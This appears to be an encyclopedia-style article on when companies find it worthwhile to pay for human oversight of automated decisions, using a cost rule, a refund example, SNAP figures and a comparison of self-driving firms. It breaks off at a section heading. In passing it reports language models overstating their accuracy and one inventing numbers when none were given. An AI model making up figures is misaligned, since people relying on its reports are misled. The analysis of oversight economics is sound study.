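# Market incentives for human oversight of automated decision-making systems

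## What human oversight is and when it pays a company to buy it

Human oversight of automated decision-making means people check, correct, overturn or stop decisions that software makes. Banks use such software to approve loans and block card payments, and insurers use it to settle claims. Online platforms use it to remove posts, retailers use it to set prices and grant refunds, and software companies use it to write and release code changes. Some of these systems follow fixed rules. Others estimate a probability from past cases, and a growing number use language models, which generate text and can act as AI agents, carrying out many steps of a task with little human direction. A company that runs one of these systems (its deployer, as opposed to the developer that built it) must decide how many people to pay to oversee it.

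An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision. Systems are harder to classify when a person gives the final approval. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a system if it assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought. Software that scores benefit applications for an official therefore counts, even though the official decides. The directive does not cover spam filters or programs that only apply an age limit from a regulation. The type of technology does not matter, so rule-based systems can count as well as generative AI.

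A person can be formally in charge of an automated decision and have no effect on it, so a formal role is not enough to establish oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight is nominal when that person lacks the time, information or authority to change the decision. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. The case of Durham Constabulary, an English police force, is less clear. Its officers kept the final say over custody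 but frequently followed a software tool's risk scores. They may have agreed with the scores, or they may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. The record of agreement would be the same in both cases.

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, wrote the distinction into privacy rules that took effect on January 1, 2026. A company is exempt from the rules on automated decisions only if a person is really involved. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), that person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyze it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

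### Forms of oversight and what they cost

Companies can place people at several points in the process, and each placement has its own bill in wages and delay.

| Form | When a person acts | Wages | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision (human in the loop) | Before any decision takes effect | One review per decision | Every decision waits |
| Monitoring with power to intervene (human on the loop) | While the system runs | Staff for every shift, largely regardless of volume | None, unless someone stops the system |
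| Sampling | Afterwards, on a random share of decisions | One review per sampled decision | None |
| Review of flagged cases | Before flagged decisions take effect | One review per flag | Only flagged cases wait |
| Appeal after the fact | When an affected person complains | One review per complaint | None for the company; the complainant waits |

Having a person approve each decision is the most expensive form of oversight, and it may not be feasible for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends approval checkpoints for some actions and lighter monitoring or batch review for others, depending on each action's risk and whether it can be reversed. Developers could then relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

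Appeal appears to be the cheapest form of oversight for the company, partly because the person harmed by an error does the work of finding it. But it misses errors in the customer's favor, such as a loan or refund granted by mistake, because nobody appeals them. In California, a company need not let consumers opt out of automated decisions if it offers an appeal to a qualified reviewer who can overturn the decision, according to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*.

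Some figures for the cost of one human check come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food benefits in the United States. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated having experienced staff review applications before any money went out. In one state that timed the work, caseworkers took under 5 minutes a case to check income alone and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes for wages and benefits, those checks cost at most $3.33 and about $5. Caseworkers make the initial decisions in SNAP, but a reviewer's time would cost the same if software made them. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Chohlas-Wood warns that such reviews could slow approvals and burden applicants with requests for documents, but the simulation includes neither effect.

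How long a check takes depends on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts extracting fields from a document with judgment-heavy work. A person can compare extracted fields with the page far faster than they could extract them, so a tool pays for itself even if someone reviews everything it produces. When the work depends on judgment, checking a decision takes nearly as much work as making it, so the tool does not pay for itself under full review, and a company that insists on it might as well have people make the decisions.

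### The decision rule

A company that counts only its own money should buy a review when the review saves more than it costs. That is the case when

e·c·L − (1 − e)·f·M > k

Here e is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, and c, the catch rate, is the share of those that the reviewer detects and corrects. L is the private cost of an uncaught error, meaning the part of the harm that falls on the company. The product of e, c and L is the average loss that one review prevents. The subtracted term accounts for the damage reviewers do, where f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides and M is the company's loss from each such override. On the right, k is the cost of one review in wages and delay.

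Card fraud shows why L and M need separate symbols. In an example from *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019), a bank that is unsure about a transaction has to know what it loses by approving a fraudulent payment and what it loses by refusing a legitimate one. L is the money lost when the software approves a fraudulent payment, and M is the lost fee and the customer's annoyance when a reviewer blocks a legitimate one. Agrawal and his coauthors treat working out these payoffs as a separate, costly human task that better prediction software does not do for the bank.

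The rule is older than modern AI. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of quality control, derived a version for factories. It says a factory should inspect every incoming part if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage later, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes two of Deming's cases. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a bad one cost $30 to put right, so testing saved money only above a defect rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, so testing every circuit wasted about $0.296 a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store saved money by checking them all.

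Deming's version assumes an inspector who catches every error and introduces none. With c = 1 and f = 0, the rule above reduces to his, which is to review when e exceeds k/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, reach the same threshold for language models deciding whether to act or hand a case to a person. If an error costs four times as much as the person's labor, the model should hand over the case whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

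Reviewers leave some errors behind, which changes the threshold and can make review not worth buying at all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the probability that a decision is still wrong after review, and shows that if this probability plus k/L reaches 1, review is not worth buying however unsure the system is. The remaining errors include both those the reviewer missed and correct decisions the reviewer made wrong. If both kinds cost the company the same amount, the paper's condition is the same inequality as the rule above.

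### A worked example

Suppose a company's software makes 100,000 refund decisions a month and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs the company $40. Each review costs $0.60, which pays for 54 seconds of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. These figures are invented, but their proportions matter. For now, we assume that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, so f = 0.

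Reviewing every decision catches 1,200 of the 2,000 errors and saves $48,000 a month, but the review costs $60,000. The company therefore loses $12,000 a month by checking, and it would lose money at any error rate below 2.5%.

Now suppose the company can flag a tenth of the decisions as doubtful, and that this tenth holds 70% of the errors. Reviewers check these 10,000 cases, find 840 of the 1,400 errors among them, and save the company $33,600 at a cost of $6,000. This approach, called risk-based review, turns a loss into a gain of $27,600 because the error rate among flagged cases is 14%, seven times the average. Reviewing the other 90,000 decisions would save a further $14,400 but cost $54,000. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a company with money for a fixed number of reviews should spend it on the cases with the largest expected saving, and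 that each further review then saves no more than the one before.

The gain is sensitive to k. Flagged review saves $3.36 per case here, so a 5-minute check like the one in SNAP would barely break even.

Wrongful overrides matter most when people review every decision. If reviewers overturned 1% of correct decisions, full review would create 980 new errors while fixing 1,200 old ones. At $40 per error, the new errors would cancel $39,200 of the $48,000 saving, before counting reviewers' wages. If people reviewed only the flagged tenth of decisions, the same 1% rate would cost $3,440.

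The cost of review therefore depends heavily on the flags. A flag can come from a statistical risk score, from the system's own stated confidence, or from a second program that points to a specific discrepancy. In the SNAP simulation, among the jurisdictions where both methods brought errors below the level that triggers a federal charge, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much, at the median, as review that combined the scores with AI flags. Part of that gap comes from Chohlas-Wood's assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Whether AI can find SNAP errors that reliably is an open question. The simulation also shows that better software alone would not be enough, because a flag drawn from the case file cannot reveal income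 that the applicant never reported. In the simulation of Massachusetts, the AI flags ran out before the state reached its target, and the remaining reduction in errors could come only from ordinary searches.

A system's own confidence is a weaker guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, all less capable than today's best, on recorded human decisions about loans, hotel bookings, toxic comments and films. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions. They also differed widely in how readily they handed a case over. GPT-5-mini tended to act on its own answer once it was right a little more than half the time, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano preferred to hand over until accuracy reached about 91%. After training, one model learned to compare expected costs and correctly chose whether to hand over on nearly every test when it was given an accuracy figure.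 Without that figure, it made numbers up, and its score fell to about 84%.

Flagged cases may also be harder than average for people, a possibility that *READY or Not* (2026) includes in its model of AI agents in companies. Reviewers might therefore catch less than 60% of the errors in the flagged tenth of cases. In the example, reviewing those cases still pays for itself as long as reviewers catch more than about 11% of the errors.

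Better software can make human review cost more than it saves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the flags stay as good as before, each flagged review saves $0.34 and costs $0.60. The company then saves money by stopping the reviews, even though the software still makes 200 wrong decisions a month.

The refund company should still review some decisions. Papadakis, an inspection engineer, stressed in a 1985 paper that Deming's advice to inspect nothing held only for a process under continuous statistical monitoring. In several of the factories the paper described, the process never became steady enough, and full inspection had to continue indefinitely. A random sample of 1,000 decisions a month would cost the company $600. Reviewers would find about one error in the sample at an error rate of 0.2%, and about twelve if the rate climbed back to 2%. Those corrections would not cover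 the cost of the sample, but the company needs the sample to learn e, which it must know to apply the rule.

### Private cost and external cost

Each error in the example costs the company $40. Suppose it also does $360 of harm to customers who go without money they are owed, or to anyone else outside the company. This $360 is the external cost, and it brings the full harm to $400 per error. Reviewing everything would then prevent $480,000 of harm for $60,000, but the company would still lose $12,000.

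Reviewing only flagged decisions narrows the gap between the company's interest and society's but does not close it. The 90,000 unreviewed decisions contain 360 errors that reviewers would have caught. Those errors cause $144,000 of total harm, and catching them would cost $54,000. If the error rate drops to 0.2%, full review is no longer worthwhile even for society, because it costs $60,000 and prevents $48,000 of harm. Reviewing the flagged tenth is still well worth it for society, since it prevents $33,600 of harm for $6,000, but the company no longer has a reason to buy it. An error rate that satisfies the company can therefore be too high for everyone else, and the dispute is over who pays for the remaining errors.

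A 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, moves that line for SNAP. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits, so money that a state overpaid was largely federal money. Under the new law, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits are due to start paying a share of the benefit bill in October 2027. The share begins at 5%, which for some states means hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The law raised L without changing the reviewer's wage or the difficulty of the cases. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, enough review to get below 6% generally costs far less than the smallest charge a state would otherwise face.

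Regulators also recommend risk-based review, but they rank risks by harm to the people affected, while a company following the decision rule ranks cases by what it stands to lose itself. The EDPS (2026) advises formal, fail-safe oversight where a system threatens people's rights and freedoms, and accepts lighter arrangements for low-risk uses. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sorts projects into four impact levels and sets stricter requirements for higher levels. A company may therefore give low priority to a wrongly refused payment to a poor customer with no other supplier, even if a regulator would put that case first.

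Companies can also get their own L wrong. *To err is algorithm* (Robohub, 2017), which derives a similar rule for supervising algorithms, points to penalties that arrive late or are hard to measure. YouTube's automated placement of adverts looked cheap until brands noticed their adverts running against hate videos, and YouTube then faced the accumulated cost all at once. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), from the research lab of the bank Santander, list four risks that standard calculations of the return on automation leave out: the loss of staff know-how, weaker capacity to recover when the system fails, exposure to later rules that require human review, and damage to public trust. They score these risks with weights chosen by their own experts, so the scores show what a bank might consider but don't estimate the losses in money. Even less is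 known about L for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) lists the harm done per unreviewed action among the quantities that no one has measured in agents at work.

### How markets can reward or penalize oversight

Market pressure reaches the decision rule through several channels, some of which favor review while others count against it.

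- Lost sales raise L when customers who meet an error, or read about one, take their business elsewhere. They need an alternative supplier to do so.
- Repair costs, such as refunds, rework and staff time spent on complaints, raise L even when customers stay.
- Price premiums reward oversight directly if buyers will pay more for decisions that a person has checked. A company can earn the premium in a month without errors, but buyers have to believe in the checking.
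- Speed usually works against review. Every hour a decision waits adds to k, and a rival that skips the wait may win the customer.
- Share prices can move either way, down after a public failure or up on news that a company has cut its wage bill.
- Insurance and damages can turn external cost into private cost. A court does so after the harm, and an insurer does so beforehand if it charges more to cover a system that nobody checks.

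There are four views on the combined effect of these pressures. The most optimistic is that poorly supervised systems lose money, so companies that cut too many reviewers notice and rehire them. Others expect competition to eliminate human oversight, because automation keeps getting cheaper while people who can verify its output remain scarce. A third group thinks markets reward only the appearance of oversight, since buyers can see that a company employs reviewers but not what share of errors they catch. Others argue that removing human reviewers is often the better decision, because in measured trials they catch too few errors, or overturn too many correct decisions, to be worth their wages.

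## The view that poorly supervised systems lose money and markets correct them

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. They argue that market forces will drive most of this change because companies will find poorly controlled AI too error-prone to be worth using.

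They use "control" broadly. Having a person approve every decision is an extreme case, and they expect it to fail in most settings because it gives up much of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer starts approving decisions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor takes the business. They have more faith in audits, monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers that halt it at a preset limit, and tight restrictions on what each system can access. A bank could fit their prediction without a reviewer for every loan, as long as it kept enough people in the right places to stop errors from costing more than those people do.

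### How the correction is supposed to work

The argument holds only if companies pay for their own errors. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that developers and deployers should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and that in many cases the market gives them enough reason to do so. In the decision rule's terms, they assume that L, the private cost of an uncaught error, is high enough to make good oversight profitable. That is plausible for a taxi company, which has to repair the car, compensate the injured and win back nervous passengers, but much less so for the refund company in the earlier example, which bears $40 of every $400 in harm.

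They also expect companies to want to see a system perform reliably on less critical work before giving it consequential decisions. In their example, a robot is sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, so a system with that flaw would never be put where it could do great damage. Self-driving cars went through a similar process. Better software let companies drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

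Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which happens after the diagnosis the tool was meant to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why organizations are slow to adopt complex models for important decisions. But the tool had passed its early tests and was already running in hospitals when the problem emerged, so the case also shows that a bad system can get past the low-stakes stage.

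On this view, companies that skip the early stages should fail because they will make errors before they have earned any trust. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that companies will always be tempted to remove people and automate larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the resulting risks to restrain them. Their precedent is the factory, where machines took over most manual labor and many remaining jobs consist of monitoring assembly lines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns.

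### Where Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to fail

Neither author thinks the correction is automatic. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and cite American steamboats in the 19th century, meatpacking and mining in the late 19th and early 20th, and garment factories and aviation in the early 20th. In each case, companies could push the cost of poor safety onto someone else, and customers or workers had trouble judging the danger. Steamboat passengers, for example, could compare fares and speeds but could not inspect the boiler. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 a stricter law sent federal inspectors to test boilers and license engineers.

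Narayanan and Kapoor say that these races end once regulation makes companies carry the cost of their own safety practices. This regulation can be inspections and standards, liability after the harm, or labels and certificates that give buyers information they cannot see for themselves. They do not present any of the five industries as a case where customers alone ended the race. The history therefore supports the conditional claim that markets punish poor oversight when L is close to the full harm, and in these industries it took a law to bring L that close.

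Social media is their example of a market that did not correct itself. The software that selects what each user sees is a kind of AI. They think companies have arguably given too little weight to its safety, while competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on it more. Regulators were slow to act. They suggest transport differs because a crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty vehicle and immediately damages the company's reputation, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds do. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

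Many decisions that companies automate fall between these cases. A wrongly refused loan harms one identifiable person and has one identifiable cause, so in principle it is as traceable as a crash. But the applicant sees only the refusal and cannot tell a software error from a correct decision. The lender may not find out either, because an applicant it rejected never gets the chance to repay.

Another exception is a company so large that its bankruptcy would come too late to matter. Markets can correct carelessness by letting companies fail only if the damage is survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a case where it might not be, in which an AI agent controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale.

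### Four self-driving companies

The essay's main modern evidence is a comparison of Waymo with Cruise, Tesla and Uber. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Waymo as the most cautious of the four and the leader in safety outcomes. They call Cruise and Tesla more aggressive, and Uber's safety culture notoriously lax. They write that market success has been strongly correlated with safety, and they think the relationship is causal.

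In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was able to brake, but federal investigators found that she had been watching a video on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and in December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

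Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors later shut the service down.

| Company | Human supervision | Notable incidents | Action by regulators | Outcome |
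|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | One safety driver per test car, previously two | Killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Arizona suspended testing | Gave up its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| Cruise | Remote staff, nobody at the wheel | Dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | California suspended driverless permits | General Motors ended funding in 2024 |
| Tesla | Monitors in the cars at first, now remote staff for some cars | Nine reported crashes in six months of 2025 | Federal inquiries open | More than 200 cars without safety drivers in September 2026 |
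| Waymo | Remote staff who answer requests from the cars | Passed stopped school buses, struck a child, entered closed freeway lanes | California barred it from freeways in November 2026 | 4,488 cars in November 2026 |

Ranking the companies by safety practice gives a different order than ranking them by the amount of human supervision. Uber had a person in the car whose only job was to watch the road. Cruise was also heavily staffed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the company employed about 1.5 support workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles.

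Waymo has far fewer support staff per car. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, which his office published, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time. They supported more than 3,000 cars and 400,000 paid rides a week, or about 43 cars per agent. That averages less than two minutes of agent time per ride, or about $1.20 at the $40 an hour used in the earlier examples. The real cost is probably lower, because about half of the agents work in the Philippines. Cruise's figure included support workers who were not on shift, so the two ratios are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

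Waymo told Markey that requests for help had fallen per mile driven, that it expected them to keep falling, and that it would adjust staffing accordingly. By its own comparison, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over the first 127 million miles without a driver. If markets rewarded Waymo for anything, it was for careful testing and gradual release, which count as control in Narayanan and Kapoor's broad sense, rather than for keeping many people on watch.

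### Who punished Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The DMV said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and had not at first shown officials footage of the car dragging the pedestrian, which the company disputed. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road in every city, and General Motors cut its budget. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

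A regulator therefore acted before the market did. Cruise was still carrying passengers when it lost its permits, and no fall in demand had forced it to stop. The market played a part, since General Motors made the final decision on commercial grounds, but by then the state had halted the business in its most important city. Without the suspension, the company's own losses from the crash would have been compensation, repairs and some bad publicity. The suspension raised L to nearly the value of the whole company.

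Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They write that losing its license was a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind Waymo. But they also call the role of regulation in the industry "small but helpful", which is hard to reconcile with the Cruise case unless "small" refers to the number of rules. Federal and state authorities did mostly limit themselves to setting standards and gathering evidence. But the threat of having a license revoked gave Cruise's competitors a reason to be careful, and customers could not have made that threat.

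The dispute over the footage also makes it harder to draw a lesson from the case, because the DMV penalized Cruise partly for its conduct toward the agency. A company with the same software and remote staff might have kept its permits if it had shown officials everything on the first day.

### Tesla's share price and the removal of its monitors

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, said it remained to be seen how much Tesla's approach to safety would cost the company. That June, Tesla began its taxi service in Austin, Texas, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat of each car. So far, investors have responded favorably each time Tesla has announced that it was removing monitors.

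In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed that the company was testing cars with nobody inside. Its shares rose as much as 4.9% the next day and closed up 3.6% (Sun, *Tesla Shares Surge Over 3% to Year-High after Musk Confirms Driverless Robotaxi*, 2025). On January 22, 2026, Musk announced that customers in Austin were riding without a monitor in the car. Tesla rose as much as 4%, according to Transport Topics, while its competitors Uber and Lyft fell more than 3% before partly recovering. The opposite movements suggest that traders were reacting to this news rather than to the market in general. In September Tesla put the first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on the streets of Austin, and its shares gained more than 5% that day (Condon, *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*, 2026).

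Saving the monitors' wages cannot explain share price movements of this size. ARY News' *Tesla shares jump as Musk confirms driverless robotaxi testing* put the company's value at $1.53 trillion in December, so a 3.6% rise was worth roughly $50 billion. By September 2026 Tesla had a little over 200 cars operating without safety drivers. Even if each had needed a monitor around the clock at $40 an hour, the monitors would have cost about $70 million a year. Investors were valuing the much larger driverless fleet they expected Tesla to have, and they took the removal of monitors as a sign that the software was nearly good enough.

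That gives managers a reason, unrelated to the decision rule, to remove people. A company that removes its monitors too early still sees its share price rise at once, but pays for additional crashes later, if at all. Tesla's shares rose on its January announcement even though it had reported nine crashes in six months from its small Austin fleet.

The company had not entirely removed human supervision either. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) reported that each car seen in Austin without a monitor had a black Tesla following it to supervise, and Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026) gave the same account. If these reports are right, Tesla was paying for at least as much supervision as before, and its shares rose because the supervision was no longer visible from the passenger seat.

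Tesla also has remote staff in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, who respond when the software or a passenger requests help. In a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla said that these staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, but it did not say how many it employs. None of the seven companies that Markey questioned, including Tesla, would disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Investors and passengers therefore cannot tell how much a company still depends on people, which makes it hard for them to reward the right amount of oversight.

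It is not clear from public crash counts whether Tesla's cars are less safe than Waymo's. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives eight crashes in the two months after the Cybercab's launch, but a count means little without the miles driven and the party at fault. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that the company's robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than its mileage. In October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began evaluating a petition about Tesla taxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes.

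In September, Tesla had about a twentieth as many driverless taxis as Waymo. This fits the prediction that cautious companies do better, but a simpler possible explanation is that Waymo started years earlier and uses radar and laser sensors that Tesla leaves out. Investors who expect Tesla to catch up may be wrong, in which case the market correction is merely late, but there is no sign of it in Tesla's share price yet.

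### Waymo's own failures in 2026

Waymo's record has worsened since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred its cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the DMV said such incursions kept recurring despite the company's corrective actions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already had to halt freeway rides in California once that year.

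Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also examining why Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Two federal agencies are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. Waymo filed two safety recalls in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. They cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

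The remote agents are not set up to prevent errors like these. Waymo told Markey that they do not watch the cars and respond only when the software sends a request. Those requests depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty, so if it does not detect any as a car enters a closed lane, no person learns of the error in time. The agents can also introduce errors. Federal accident investigators found that one Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's software can reject an agent's suggestion, but did not in this case.

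Customers do not appear to have penalized Waymo before the DMV did. The company completed about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage across five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Passengers may have judged correctly that the cars were still safer than human drivers. They also had little reason to care about closed construction lanes, where the people most at risk are road workers.

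Waymo's response to the ban is better evidence for the optimists. The DMV's order applied only in California, yet Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. It may have feared for its reputation or expected other regulators to follow. Either way, it gave up revenue outside California although no authority there had yet ordered it to.

### Whether four companies can support a causal claim

The comparison is very weak statistical evidence. Tesla's outcome is still open, which leaves three settled cases, only one of them a survivor. If safety made no difference and exactly one of the three was bound to survive, the most careful company would still have had a one-in-three chance of being the survivor. The people who ranked the companies on safety also already knew which ones had failed, and a company that has killed someone will look careless in retrospect.

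Money could explain both Waymo's caution and its success. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, well before the others, and its parent could fund it for years without demanding a return. Such a company can test slowly. One with less time and money has to take more risks and is also more likely to run out of funds, so safer companies would be more likely to survive even if customers and regulators ignored safety.

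Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in 2022 because they had decided that profits were too far off. No regulator had suspended its permits, and it had no crash comparable to Uber's or Cruise's. Cruise was losing well over $1 billion a year, and General Motors might have closed it even without the crash and permit suspension of October 2023.

The sequence of events at each company is stronger evidence than the correlation. At both Uber and Cruise, a serious injury was followed by a suspension and then a retreat from the business. It is reasonable to read those events as causal, even though neither company was certain to succeed otherwise. But the apparent cause in both cases is a public authority stopping the service after visible harm. To support its broader prediction that poorly controlled AI fails because it makes no business sense, the essay would need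 cases in which a company lost money on its errors and restored human oversight without being ordered to.

Self-driving cars are also an unusually favorable case for the argument. The harm happens in public, often on camera, the company's name is on the vehicle, and the company needs a permit that an official can withdraw within weeks. An insurer that wrongly rejects claims or a shop that wrongly refuses refunds rarely faces any of these conditions.

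## The view that competition drives human oversight out

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push companies away from human oversight, the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. As AI systems get better at a wide range of mental work, companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind companies that let the software decide, possibly so far that they could no longer compete. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry more broadly that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and government once none of these depends on human labor, and removing human overseers is one step toward that outcome.

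Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that a company may lose to a less careful rival if it has a person approve every decision. They disagree about cheaper forms of control, such as audits, monitoring and automatic limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to survive because they save the company money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely supervise AI labor at all, because there will be too much of it and it will be too fast and too complex.

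### Speed, scale and skill

Part of the disadvantage of human review is delay. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. Even a good reviewer's approval is worthless if the price moves before they have read the proposed trade. In the decision rule, delay raises k, the cost of a review.

Human review is harder to scale than software. A company can copy software for the price of the computing power and run it around the clock, but a skilled reviewer takes years to train. The refund company in the earlier example needs about nine full-time reviewers to check 100,000 decisions a month at 54 seconds each. If its business grows tenfold, it can rent more servers in an afternoon, but it has to find about 85 more reviewers. The cost of review per decision stays the same, so growth alone does not make checking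 unprofitable. But the need to hire reviewers slows the company's expansion, and Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

Companies and workers may also stop investing in a skill well before software can replace it, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects software to take over claims assessment within ten years has little reason to train as an assessor now, and an insurer has little reason to pay for the training. As fewer assessors qualify, human review becomes more expensive, which strengthens the case for automation.

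The paper also argues that employers of human workers face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. This is less true now than when the paper was written. Under California's 2026 privacy rules, a company is exempt from the requirements for automated decisions if a competent person is really involved, which gives it a reason to keep a person involved.

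This view is a forecast that does not rest on data about companies, and it depends on how much the oversight was worth. Competition discourages oversight that costs more than it saves, but some oversight saves money overall. In the refund example, reviewing every decision costs the company 12 cents a decision more than it saves, so a rival that reviewed nothing could undercut it. But a company that reviewed only the flagged tenth of decisions would be about 28 cents a decision better off than the rival that reviewed nothing, and could undercut both companies.

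In many of the decisions Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, a company bears the losses from its own mistakes, as when a manufacturer picks a bad supplier. Removing the reviewer from such decisions gives a lasting advantage only if the reviewer was catching too few errors to justify the delay. That may well happen, but customers would not then suffer from more errors. The concern about human influence would remain, and no single customer has much reason to pay to preserve that influence.

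Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reaches a similar conclusion from corporate law. Directors may have to monitor the software their company relies on. But once tax software is better than human specialists, Fagan thinks directors could probably meet this duty just by making sure that it stays better, for example by keeping it up to date. Similarly, nobody expects an accountant to check a spreadsheet's arithmetic by hand. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, stress the race between companies, which pushes them to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Unlike the checks in Fagan's example, this testing is still needed when companies skip it.

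### A model with two costs

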